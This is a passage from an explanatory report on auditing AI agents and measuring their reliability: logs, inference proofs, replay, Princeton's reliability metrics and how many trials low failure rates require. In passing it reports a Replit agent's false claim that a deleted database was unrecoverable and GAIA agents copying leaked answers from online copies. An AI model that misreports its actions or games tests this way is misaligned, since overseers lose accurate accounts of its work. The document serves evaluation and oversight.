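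The log may also be incomplete. If a refund goes out through a program that isn't connected to the recorder, the log will have no entry for it, and the codes in the log will still be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system doesn't guarantee completeness. An auditor can detect a missing batch, because the next one refers back to it, but can't detect an event that the recorder never received. If an intruder takes over the computer, every entry written after that point is suspect. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can certify its software, which would make the recorder harder to bypass.

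The shop can check payments more simply, by comparing its log with the bank's own records. If the bank statement shows 815 refunds and the log shows 812, three bypassed the recorder. A refused refund leaves no trace at the bank, so the customer who complains in June would have only the shop's log to rely on. The shop could fix this by sending every customer a receipt with the entry's number and hash, like the one PunkGo returns to an agent. If the shop later dropped or changed the entry, the receipt would no longer match the log.

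### Recovering responsibility without logs

Logs often get separated from the text they explain. When someone copies an agent's answer into an email or a report, the record of which agent wrote each part is lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), by some of the same researchers as *Auditable Agents*, proposes a remedy called implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it chooses. The shift is too small for a reader to notice, but an auditor who holds all the keys can measure it statistically and estimate which agent wrote each passage.

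In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the real ones by 81% to 84%, and the recovered order of the agents scored 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. When every agent identifier was removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the figure is a simple share of correct answers, it's no better than chance, though Nian and colleagues call it "non-trivial". The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests that the measure is stricter than a simple share.

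The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong, and the builder must be able to adjust the model's word choices, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do. The tests covered accidental damage to the text, not deliberate attempts to remove the signal. Even a perfect attribution would show only which agent wrote a sentence about a refund, not whether the refund followed the rules, so it can't replace a log.

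### Showing which model ran

The shop's log may name the model that handled a request, but the shop usually knows this only from the provider. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as sending some requests to a smaller model, storing the model's numbers less precisely or dropping part of a long conversation. Any of these would make the system different from the version the shop tested, so the shop's reliability figure might no longer apply.

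Outsiders have three main ways to check. Song and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare what each one requires.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust or hold | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker's keys, the firmware and the protected area's resistance to attack | Low |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions and a fingerprint of the model published in advance | Very high |
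| Re-running the request | The model's weights, the full prompt and the random seed | About one more run |

With hardware attestation, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, since the model runs normally and nobody has to compute a proof of the calculation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which customers' data is readable only on servers that have passed such a check. Song objects that attestation moves the trust to the chip maker and works only on certain processors.

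An attestation also covers only what the chip measured. Otsuka and colleagues similarly note that the standard credentials for agents identify the software container, not the model weights or instructions inside it. So the shop should ask whether the attested hash includes the weights.

To use zero-knowledge proofs, the provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. For each answer, it then computes a proof that those weights generated the text, without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), the system proves about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, on one H100, a data-centre chip. According to Xia and colleagues, an older system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove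 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model on an earlier chip, or about 2.6 tokens a second.

FlashProve is still slow. Song estimates that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to process the same text as a prompt, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range of 70 to 95. If each of the refund agent's 20 steps processed 1,000 tokens, proving a full day of requests at 110 tokens a second would take about 50 hours of chip time. Proving one disputed request would take about three minutes, which seems much more practical. *Sable* (2026) notes that FlashProve works with texts of 1,024 tokens, and longer ones would probably need more computation per token.

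The proof may also cover a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer. Most proof systems need whole numbers, while commercial servers use rounded decimals. Song points out that the two versions can diverge on long texts, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof. FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking random samples of the calculation the server ran. Its default settings would still let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every answer. That may be enough to catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, but changing a single word can reverse an answer, such as whether a customer gets a refund. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the tokens would raise the cost about 6.6 times.

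*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the overhead further by having the provider reveal only a few sampled values from the calculation. The provider can commit to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the assurance is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee because it relies on an assumption about how different models' internal values can be told apart.

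*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that in some systems, a valid proof establishes only that some set of weights would give the output, not that the advertised model gave it. Publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights in advance ties every answer to those weights, but it doesn't show that they perform well. Reliability tests should therefore use answers that carry the same fingerprint.

### Why a second run may not match

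A customer of a closed model can't check an answer by re-running the request, because the provider keeps the weights and may add hidden instructions to the prompt. Even a verifier who has everything needed to re-run it may get a different answer, because computers round numbers as they add them.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of additions, and their order can change with the number of requests the provider's server is processing together.

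Even at temperature zero, such a difference can reverse a near-tie, for example when "approve" scores 0.4301 and "deny" scores 0.4300. The model then continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer can change completely.

A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, about 18% of 2,000-token answers would fail to match word for word even without cheating. A better test gives the model the recorded answer and checks whether each token had the highest score or came very close, so one changed token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. But the verifier has to decide how close is enough, and a generous limit could let through a version of the model that is slightly cheaper to run. Another option is software that always adds numbers in the same order, which Xia and colleagues mention as a way to make repeated runs comparable.

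Agents make replay harder because the world changes between runs. If the refund agent looks up the order again in June, it may find that the customer has since returned the kettle. The verifier therefore has to use the tool results from the March log and must not call the payment system. This means replay depends on the same detailed record it would help to check.

### Actions and explanations

An agent's log can also include the model's written reasons for its decisions. The refund agent might write, "I refused because the parcel arrived 45 days ago." The model generates this text like any other output, and it may not describe what led to the decision. A hash chain can show that nobody edited the sentence, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model wrote it, but neither shows that it is accurate. The Replit agent's statement that nobody could restore the deleted database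 was also generated by a model, and it was wrong.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action that the model proposed, the rules that applied, any approval and the result. They leave out the model's written reasoning, arguing that it varies between models, that it may contain private information and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The Singapore consensus recommends recording it. That seems better where the contract allows, because the reasoning can suggest where to look, but the shop should store it separately from the actions and not treat it as evidence of them.

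An auditor can test parts of an explanation. If the log has no call to the order database, the agent never looked up the 45 days. Even if the call is there, the date may not be the reason for the refusal. To check, the shop could rerun the request several times with the delivery date changed to 12 days ago and the payment system disconnected. If the agent still refuses about as often, the date probably wasn't the reason.

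## Measuring reliability in repeated tests

Rerunning one refund request can test an agent's explanation of a single decision. The shop can measure how the agent behaves in general by rerunning a few hundred past requests with varied wording, tools and conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out a detailed procedure for this and applied it to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

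### How the Princeton test works

The procedure uses two existing sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has one short correct answer. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. A second model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy as it looks up bookings, changes them and pays refunds. Ordinary software compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one, so nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

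Each agent does every task five times under identical conditions, at temperature zero if the model has that setting. The researchers then repeat the tasks with something changed.

To vary the wording, GPT-4o writes five versions of each task in the style of a hurried customer, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. A polite request about a broken kettle might become "kettle from may 3 came broken, refund pls". The clean-up that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes stray formatting and very short versions, but it doesn't check that each version keeps the original meaning. The agent could be marked down because a version left out the date.

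The test varies the interfaces by having the tools return the same facts in a different format. For example, a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM.

To test how the agent handles faults, the software simulates timeouts, server errors and lost connections on 20% of tool calls. But in the paper's printed code, the software retries each of these calls up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) outlast the retries, so the agent encounters an error on about 2% of its calls. This is a fairly mild test, and the shop would need a higher simulated fault rate if its payment system fails more often than that.

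After each task, the agent rates its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o reads the record of the run, lists any rules the agent broke and grades how serious each violation was. The results feed into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
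| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs' mixes of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of actions that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
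| Robustness | Interfaces | Accuracy with changed interfaces ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with reworded tasks ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
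| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in runs with a violation |

An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and uses only the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because it could hide a rare disaster. They report safety separately:

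safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity in those runs)

Only the worst violation in each run counts, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Because the score multiplies the violation rate by the average severity, agents with different violations can get the same score. An agent with medium-severity violations in 4% of runs and one with high-severity violations in 2% both score 0.98, so a buyer also needs the rate and the severity separately.

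### Why an agent that always fails scores 1

Outcome consistency for a single task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. If the refund agent handles a request correctly in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An even split between success and failure scores 0, and success in every run scores 1. If the agent fails every time, p is 0, and (0 − 1)² is also 1.

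The formula measures only how predictable the outcome is, so the score means little without the model's accuracy. On Princeton's page for the GAIA benchmark, the least accurate of the 15 models answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as any other model's.

A small number of runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. Five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes they agree by luck. A request with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is 0. For K independent runs, the shop can correct the average score with

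corrected consistency = (K × score − 1) / (K − 1)

The Princeton team chose to describe the runs it observed and doesn't correct for the small number of runs. An earlier version of its formula did, but it gave 0 to every task without a unanimous outcome, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. Four readers independently spotted the mistake.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

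Two other measures have similar names and nearly opposite meanings. For a task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

One measure is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, and another is the chance that at least one does. A tester calculates either measure for each task and then averages over the tasks. Averaging accuracy over the tasks first would hide the difference between an agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, and an agent that has an 80% chance of success on every task.

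| Measure | Same 80% of tasks every time | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass^10 | 80% | 11% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A vendor who reports pass@5 for the second agent can advertise almost perfect performance. That figure is useful if something can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs tests on five candidate programs. It is less useful for the shop, which has to give each customer a single decision.

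But pass^5 doesn't measure the share of customers who get the right answer either. The refund agent handles each request once, so both agents would fail about 200 of the 1,000 daily requests. Pass^k adds information about repeated requests. If the agent wrongly approves a certain ineligible refund 20% of the time, a customer who asks for it in five separate conversations has a 67% chance of getting the money.

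Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 for 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, led with 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 33%. Toloka sells data to AI developers and ran the study itself. Under the study's most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 reached only about 60%. If that scoring counts a task as solved when any of the five runs succeeds, GPT-5.5 failed all five runs on most of the tasks it didn't pass under pass^5, so voting or retrying would have helped little.

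### Confidence as a warning

Suppose the refund agent is right on 80% of requests and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate. But its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance, because it reports the same confidence for good and bad decisions. The shop couldn't use these confidence scores to choose which requests to send to staff.

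The Brier score is meant to capture both properties, but it gives this agent 0.84:

1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84

An agent that was right 95% of the time and always stated 95% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.95, even though its confidence would give no warning of which answers were wrong. Higher accuracy therefore raises this part of the reliability score by itself, although Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability independently of accuracy. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded 79.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.844. It would have scored 0.837 by stating 79.5% confidence after every task.

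For the shop, discrimination matters most because it determines how many bad decisions staff would catch by reviewing the least confident ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that on τ-bench, selecting runs by confidence worked about as well as selecting them at random for most models, and modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

The agent also reports its confidence too late in this test, after it has finished the task and a refund has already gone out. The shop would have to request the figure just before the payment step and test it there. One reader who reviewed the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, adds that self-reported confidence can change with the phrasing of the question. Rabanser and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that customers of closed models usually can't see the model's internal probabilities, so self-reports are the practical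 option.

A related test measures whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported that GPT-5.5 struggled to distinguish what it knew from what it didn't. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions the model guessed on instead of declining, out of those it couldn't answer correctly.

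This rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and 60% of the rest wrongly is wrong on 6% of all questions. One that answers 60% correctly and 10% of the rest wrongly is wrong on 4%, but leaves 36% unanswered. The refund agent would hand those unanswered questions to staff.

### What the 15 models scored

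The tracker averages each model's results on GAIA and τ-bench. Across the 15 models, consistency ranged from 0.69 to 0.84. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. On GAIA, cost and effort also varied widely between runs of the same task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more routes to a solution.

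Robustness ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. Most models handled faults and changed interfaces well, perhaps partly because the fault test was mild. Rewording the task produced larger differences between models. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where a small misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

Predictability had the widest range, from 0.43 to 0.84. Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA and got worse in some recent models.

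Safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. Every model scored at least 0.99 on GAIA, where agents mostly look things up. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The tracker also has pages on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2, Claude 3 Haiku and Google's models, which give these τ-bench results.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to wording | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance | Overall score |
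|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

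GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 overall but failed about a fifth of the tasks, so the score doesn't mean it is 89% reliable. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, failed four fifths of the tasks and broke a rule in 64% of runs, but still scored 0.70. It got full marks for robustness to wording because its accuracy was no lower when the instructions were reworded. The PREreview reviewer also objects to the equal weights in the score, since a rule violation at a bank costs far more than an unpredictable computing bill. A buyer should therefore disregard the overall score and look at the metrics that matter for the job.

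This scale also affects the study's main conclusion, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. The models' average accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability scores ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. If an agent that fails most tasks already scores near 0.7, the score has little room to rise. Individual metrics, such as discrimination on GAIA, give stronger evidence for the conclusion.

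The τ-bench results come from few runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, which fits three runs of each of 26 tasks, not the five runs the paper describes. The other accuracies in the table also fit three runs. The consistency scores then imply that GPT-5.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 21 tasks and GPT-5.2 on 20, so the difference between their scores of 0.83 and 0.79 is a single task. The same figures put GPT-5.5's pass^3 at 69% or 73% and its pass@3 at 88% or 92%.

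Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested agents on each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. Testing at temperature zero may also make agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures some tasks need.

Rankings can also change from one benchmark to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a consistency of 0.81 on τ-bench and 0.76 on GAIA. GPT-5.5 scored higher on τ-bench (0.84) but lower on GAIA (0.61), according to Princeton's summary page for that model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings depend on the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the grader, and recommends a statistical analysis that separates an agent's general ability from its fit with particular tasks. The simplest remedy for the shop is to test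 on its own refund requests.

In late November 2026, the tracker included no model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May. Its results therefore can't establish whether the latest models are more reliable.

### Whether greater capability will make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate reliability measures will remain useful in practice as models improve. Some people expect these measures to become unnecessary, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this reasoning for a perfect model, but they note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. They also point out that a model can do well on a benchmark and much worse when someone rewords the tasks.

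The objection seems stronger for some metrics than for others. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so the shop learns a lot by measuring it. At 99.9%, the refund agent's target, consistency must be at least 0.996, so measuring it adds almost nothing. But the shop would still have to measure the severity of failures separately. It would also need the perturbation tests, because customers' wording and the shop's software will change after the accuracy test.

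### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks. An earlier audit found faults in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Princeton's page on the remaining tasks describes the faults. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights in violation of the policy. Some tasks were ambiguous or involved dates that had already passed.

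An agent could therefore fail despite following the policy, or pass despite breaking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on all 50 tasks in Princeton's version and 71.8% on the 26 without known faults. Grading errors may not explain the whole difference, because the 26 tasks may also be easier. Calibration improved noticeably on the smaller set, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, since a wrong key can produce the same failure every time.

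The shop would have this problem if it used past staff decisions as the answer key. If staff had decided 1 in 100 requests wrongly, an agent that made no mistakes would appear to fail on 1% of them, ten times its target rate. Someone should review every case where the agent's decision differs from the staff's, although this won't reveal cases where both made the same mistake.

Errors in a test can also make an agent look better than it is. The Princeton team found three ways its agents could get the answers to GAIA: the correct answer was in a file the agent could open, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases, the agent went straight to an online copy. The team closed these routes and reran the tests. It also fixed errors that had made the agents look worse, including a missing software component that caused every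 task with an Excel file to fail.

Before that, the team had withdrawn some τ-bench results from its general leaderboard because the agent's file of worked examples included tasks from the test, according to Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline*. The shop would have the same problem if it tested its agent on requests that also appear in the agent's instructions as examples.

### How to correct for a grader's mistakes

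Software can check most of the refund agent's work by comparing the payment and the decision with the correct ones, as τ-bench does. It can't easily judge whether a reply to a customer was misleading, so many testers use another AI model as a grader. The grader also makes mistakes, which matter most when real failures are rare.

Let f be the true failure rate, d the share of failures that the grader detects, and a the share of good results that it wrongly flags. Then

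measured failure rate = fd + (1 − f)a

Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.1% of requests, and the grader detects every failure but also flags 1% of good results. The measured rate is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1%. The agent meets its target of about 1 failure in 1,000 requests but appears to fail eleven times as often. Solving the equation for f gives the correction:

true failure rate = (measured failure rate − a) / (d − a)

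In this case, that is (0.01099 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or 0.1%. But the correction works only if the shop knows the false-alarm rate very accurately. If it believed the rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, it would calculate a failure rate of 0.2%, twice the true figure. If it believed 1.1%, the result would be slightly below zero.

For rare failures, it's usually better to have people check everything the grader flags. On an average day, the shop's staff would review 11 requests and confirm one failure. This removes the false alarms, if the staff judge correctly, but doesn't find the failures the grader misses. To estimate those, the shop could plant known errors, such as 50 replies that misstate the returns policy. If the grader caught 40, d would be 0.8, and the shop should divide its confirmed failure rate by 0.8. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because a grader that catches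 obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones. A grader from the same company as the agent's model may also make the same errors about the policy as the agent, since related models often share errors.

The Princeton safety results depend on grading by GPT-4o, and the study gives no error rate for it. GPT-5.5's compliance score corresponds to violations in 5 of 78 runs, and GPT-4o checked each run against four main rules. If it wrongly reported a violation in 1% of those checks, it would have flagged about three runs by mistake. Rabanser and colleagues list the use of an AI judge among their limitations and plan to develop human-validated safety metrics.

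## How many trials a reliability figure needs

Even with a perfect grader, Princeton's 78 runs would be too few to show that an agent rarely breaks rules. If the agent had broken no rules in any of them, its true violation rate could still be almost 4% at 95% confidence. The refund agent's target is fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 requests, and the shop can calculate in advance how many trials it needs to test that.

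### The bound for a test without failures

Suppose the agent fails on each request with probability f, independently of the others. It then gets through n requests without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of f at which such a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

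f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact numbers. Establishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572. Pieces, a medical AI company, once advertised a rate of 1 in 100,000 for severe errors. The shop receives 3,000 requests in three days but would need ten months to receive 300,000. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so even a perfect result on it couldn't establish a rate of 1 in 1,000.

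If the test has failures, the bound is the rate at which that many failures or fewer would happen 5% of the time, as *CORE-RL* (2026) explains. For one failure,

(1 − f)^n + nf(1 − f)^(n − 1) = 0.05

which gives f ≈ 4.74/n. A single failure therefore raises the requirement for 1 in 100,000 from about 300,000 requests to about 474,000.

| Failures allowed | Requests needed for 1 in 1,000 | Requests needed for 1 in 100,000 | Chance that an agent twice as good as the target passes | Chance that an agent ten times as good passes |
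|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 775,000 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 1.7 million | 77% | Over 99.9% |

An agent that averages one failure in 2,000 requests easily meets the shop's target, but it would usually fail the smallest test, which is 3,000 requests with no failures allowed. The shop should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few failures, and set the number of requests and allowed failures before testing begins. An agent that averages one failure in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing the smallest test. If its vendor ran that test ten times and reported only the best result, the vendor would have a 40% chance of reporting a pass.

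If the shop repairs a fault found in testing, it must restart the count, because the results apply only to the version it tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes. It also needs a bigger test if its grader misses failures. If the grader detects 80% of them, 3,000 requests without a detected failure give an upper bound of 0.125% on the failure rate, rather than 0.1%.

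### Why five runs of one request aren't five trials

The shop could also reach 3,000 runs by taking 600 past requests and running each five times. But if the agent misreads the returns policy on one run of a request, it will often do so on the other four. The formula for correlated votes applies here too:

effective number of trials = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation between runs of the same request. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 3,000 runs are worth about 1,000 independent trials. If none of them failed, the bound would be about 0.3%, three times the target.

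Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. A more careful method, the beta-binomial model, gives each request its own failure rate and yields a bound of about 0.22% for this test. If all five runs of a request always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 600 trials and the bound would be 0.5%.

The shop can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because it would need failures to see whether they cluster. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 for two agents on the GAIA benchmark, with 64 runs per question. Those agents failed often, though, and rare failures may cluster differently.

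Mustahsan and colleagues also show that new tasks add more information than repeated runs. If difficulty varies between tasks five times as much as outcomes vary between runs, 100 tasks run four times each give a margin of error 68% smaller than 10 tasks run 40 times each. (An earlier formula in the same paper divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent, which makes the margin too small.) The shop has thousands of past requests, so it should run 3,000 different ones once each and repeat runs only to measure consistency.

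Counting repeated runs as independent trials can make a small study look much more conclusive than it is. In the chemical-hazard test by Tunctürk and colleagues, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs on nine substances. The upper bound on its error rate is 3.3% if each run counts as an independent trial, but 28% if each substance does. Repeated grading has the same limitation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model typically provided as much information as one to two independent ratings.

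A published result can also leave the unit of the claim unclear. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led Claude 2, an early model, to give a harmful response. Kaur points out that the model answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those responses were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that led to harmful responses, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users would experience. If a tester sends an agent a hundred messages and adapts each to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole conversation as one trial.

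### What one error-free run of a million steps shows

MAKER completed 1,048,575 steps of the Towers of Hanoi without an error. If the steps were independent, the rule of three would put its per-step error rate after voting below about 1 in 350,000. But the run was only one trial of the whole task. With n = 1, the equation gives f = 0.95, so at 95% confidence the run shows only that the system completes the task more than 5% of the time.

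The two calculations give the same result for the full puzzle, because a system that makes an error once in 350,000 steps has a 5% chance of completing a million without an error. They differ on what the run implies for other tasks. If steps are independent, the run also shows that a 10,000-step version of the same work would succeed at least 97% of the time. This doesn't follow without independence, since a fault that affects whole runs might have been absent from this one. To show 90% reliability on the full puzzle without assuming independence between steps, the researchers would need 29 error-free runs, and for 99% they would need 299.

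Shared causes also undermine failure rates calculated by multiplying the results of separate tests. Suppose a fraudster has to get past the refund agent's identity check and then persuade it to approve an ineligible refund. The shop tests each stage separately and finds that each fails at most 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates puts the fraudster's chance of success at no more than 1 in 10,000. But if a bad software update disables both checks in 1% of conversations, the fraudster succeeds 1 time in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the limit on each stage's failure rate has to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation, not just on average.

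To test whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, a tester can start the agent at each stage and record whether it gets past. In one case, the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The tester wants to claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only 10. The shop would similarly need a stricter test if a fraudster could resume a half-finished conversation.

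### When the test mix differs from real use

Suppose the refund agent fails on four of a vendor's 4,000 test requests, and the vendor reports 99.9% reliability. The shop's requests include twice as many disputes about damaged goods as the test did.

| Type of request | Number tested | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of the shop's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3,800 | 2 | 0.05% | 95% | 90% |
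| Damage dispute | 200 | 2 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To correct for this, the shop weights each type's failure rate by its share of real requests, a method that *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also recommends:

0.90 × 0.053% + 0.10 × 1% ≈ 0.15%

The same agent would therefore fail about 1.5 times a day at this shop instead of once. If disputes rose to 30% of requests after Christmas, its failure rate would be about 0.34%.

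Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain, because it gives more influence to a type with few tests. If the agent had passed all 4,000 requests, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.075%. But this ignores the possibility that all the agent's failures are disputes. Allowing for it gives

upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of (share in real use ÷ number tested)

For disputes, the bound is 3 × 0.10 / 200, or 0.15%, so even a perfect score on this test would miss the shop's target. If the 4,000 requests had matched the shop's mix, the ratio would be the same for both types and the bound would again be 0.075%.

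The formula doesn't cover types of request that the test left out. If 1% of customers write in a language that nobody tested, the agent could fail on all of them, which alone would be ten times the target failure rate. Kaur notes more generally that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in real use unless something links the mix of requests in the test to the mix in real use. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user messages. Text similarity was about 0.18 between prompts within the sets, but only about 0.06 between the prompts and the real messages. Results on these sets are therefore a poor guide to everyday reliability, though the sets may still be good tests of attacks, since the real messages came from ordinary use.

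### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

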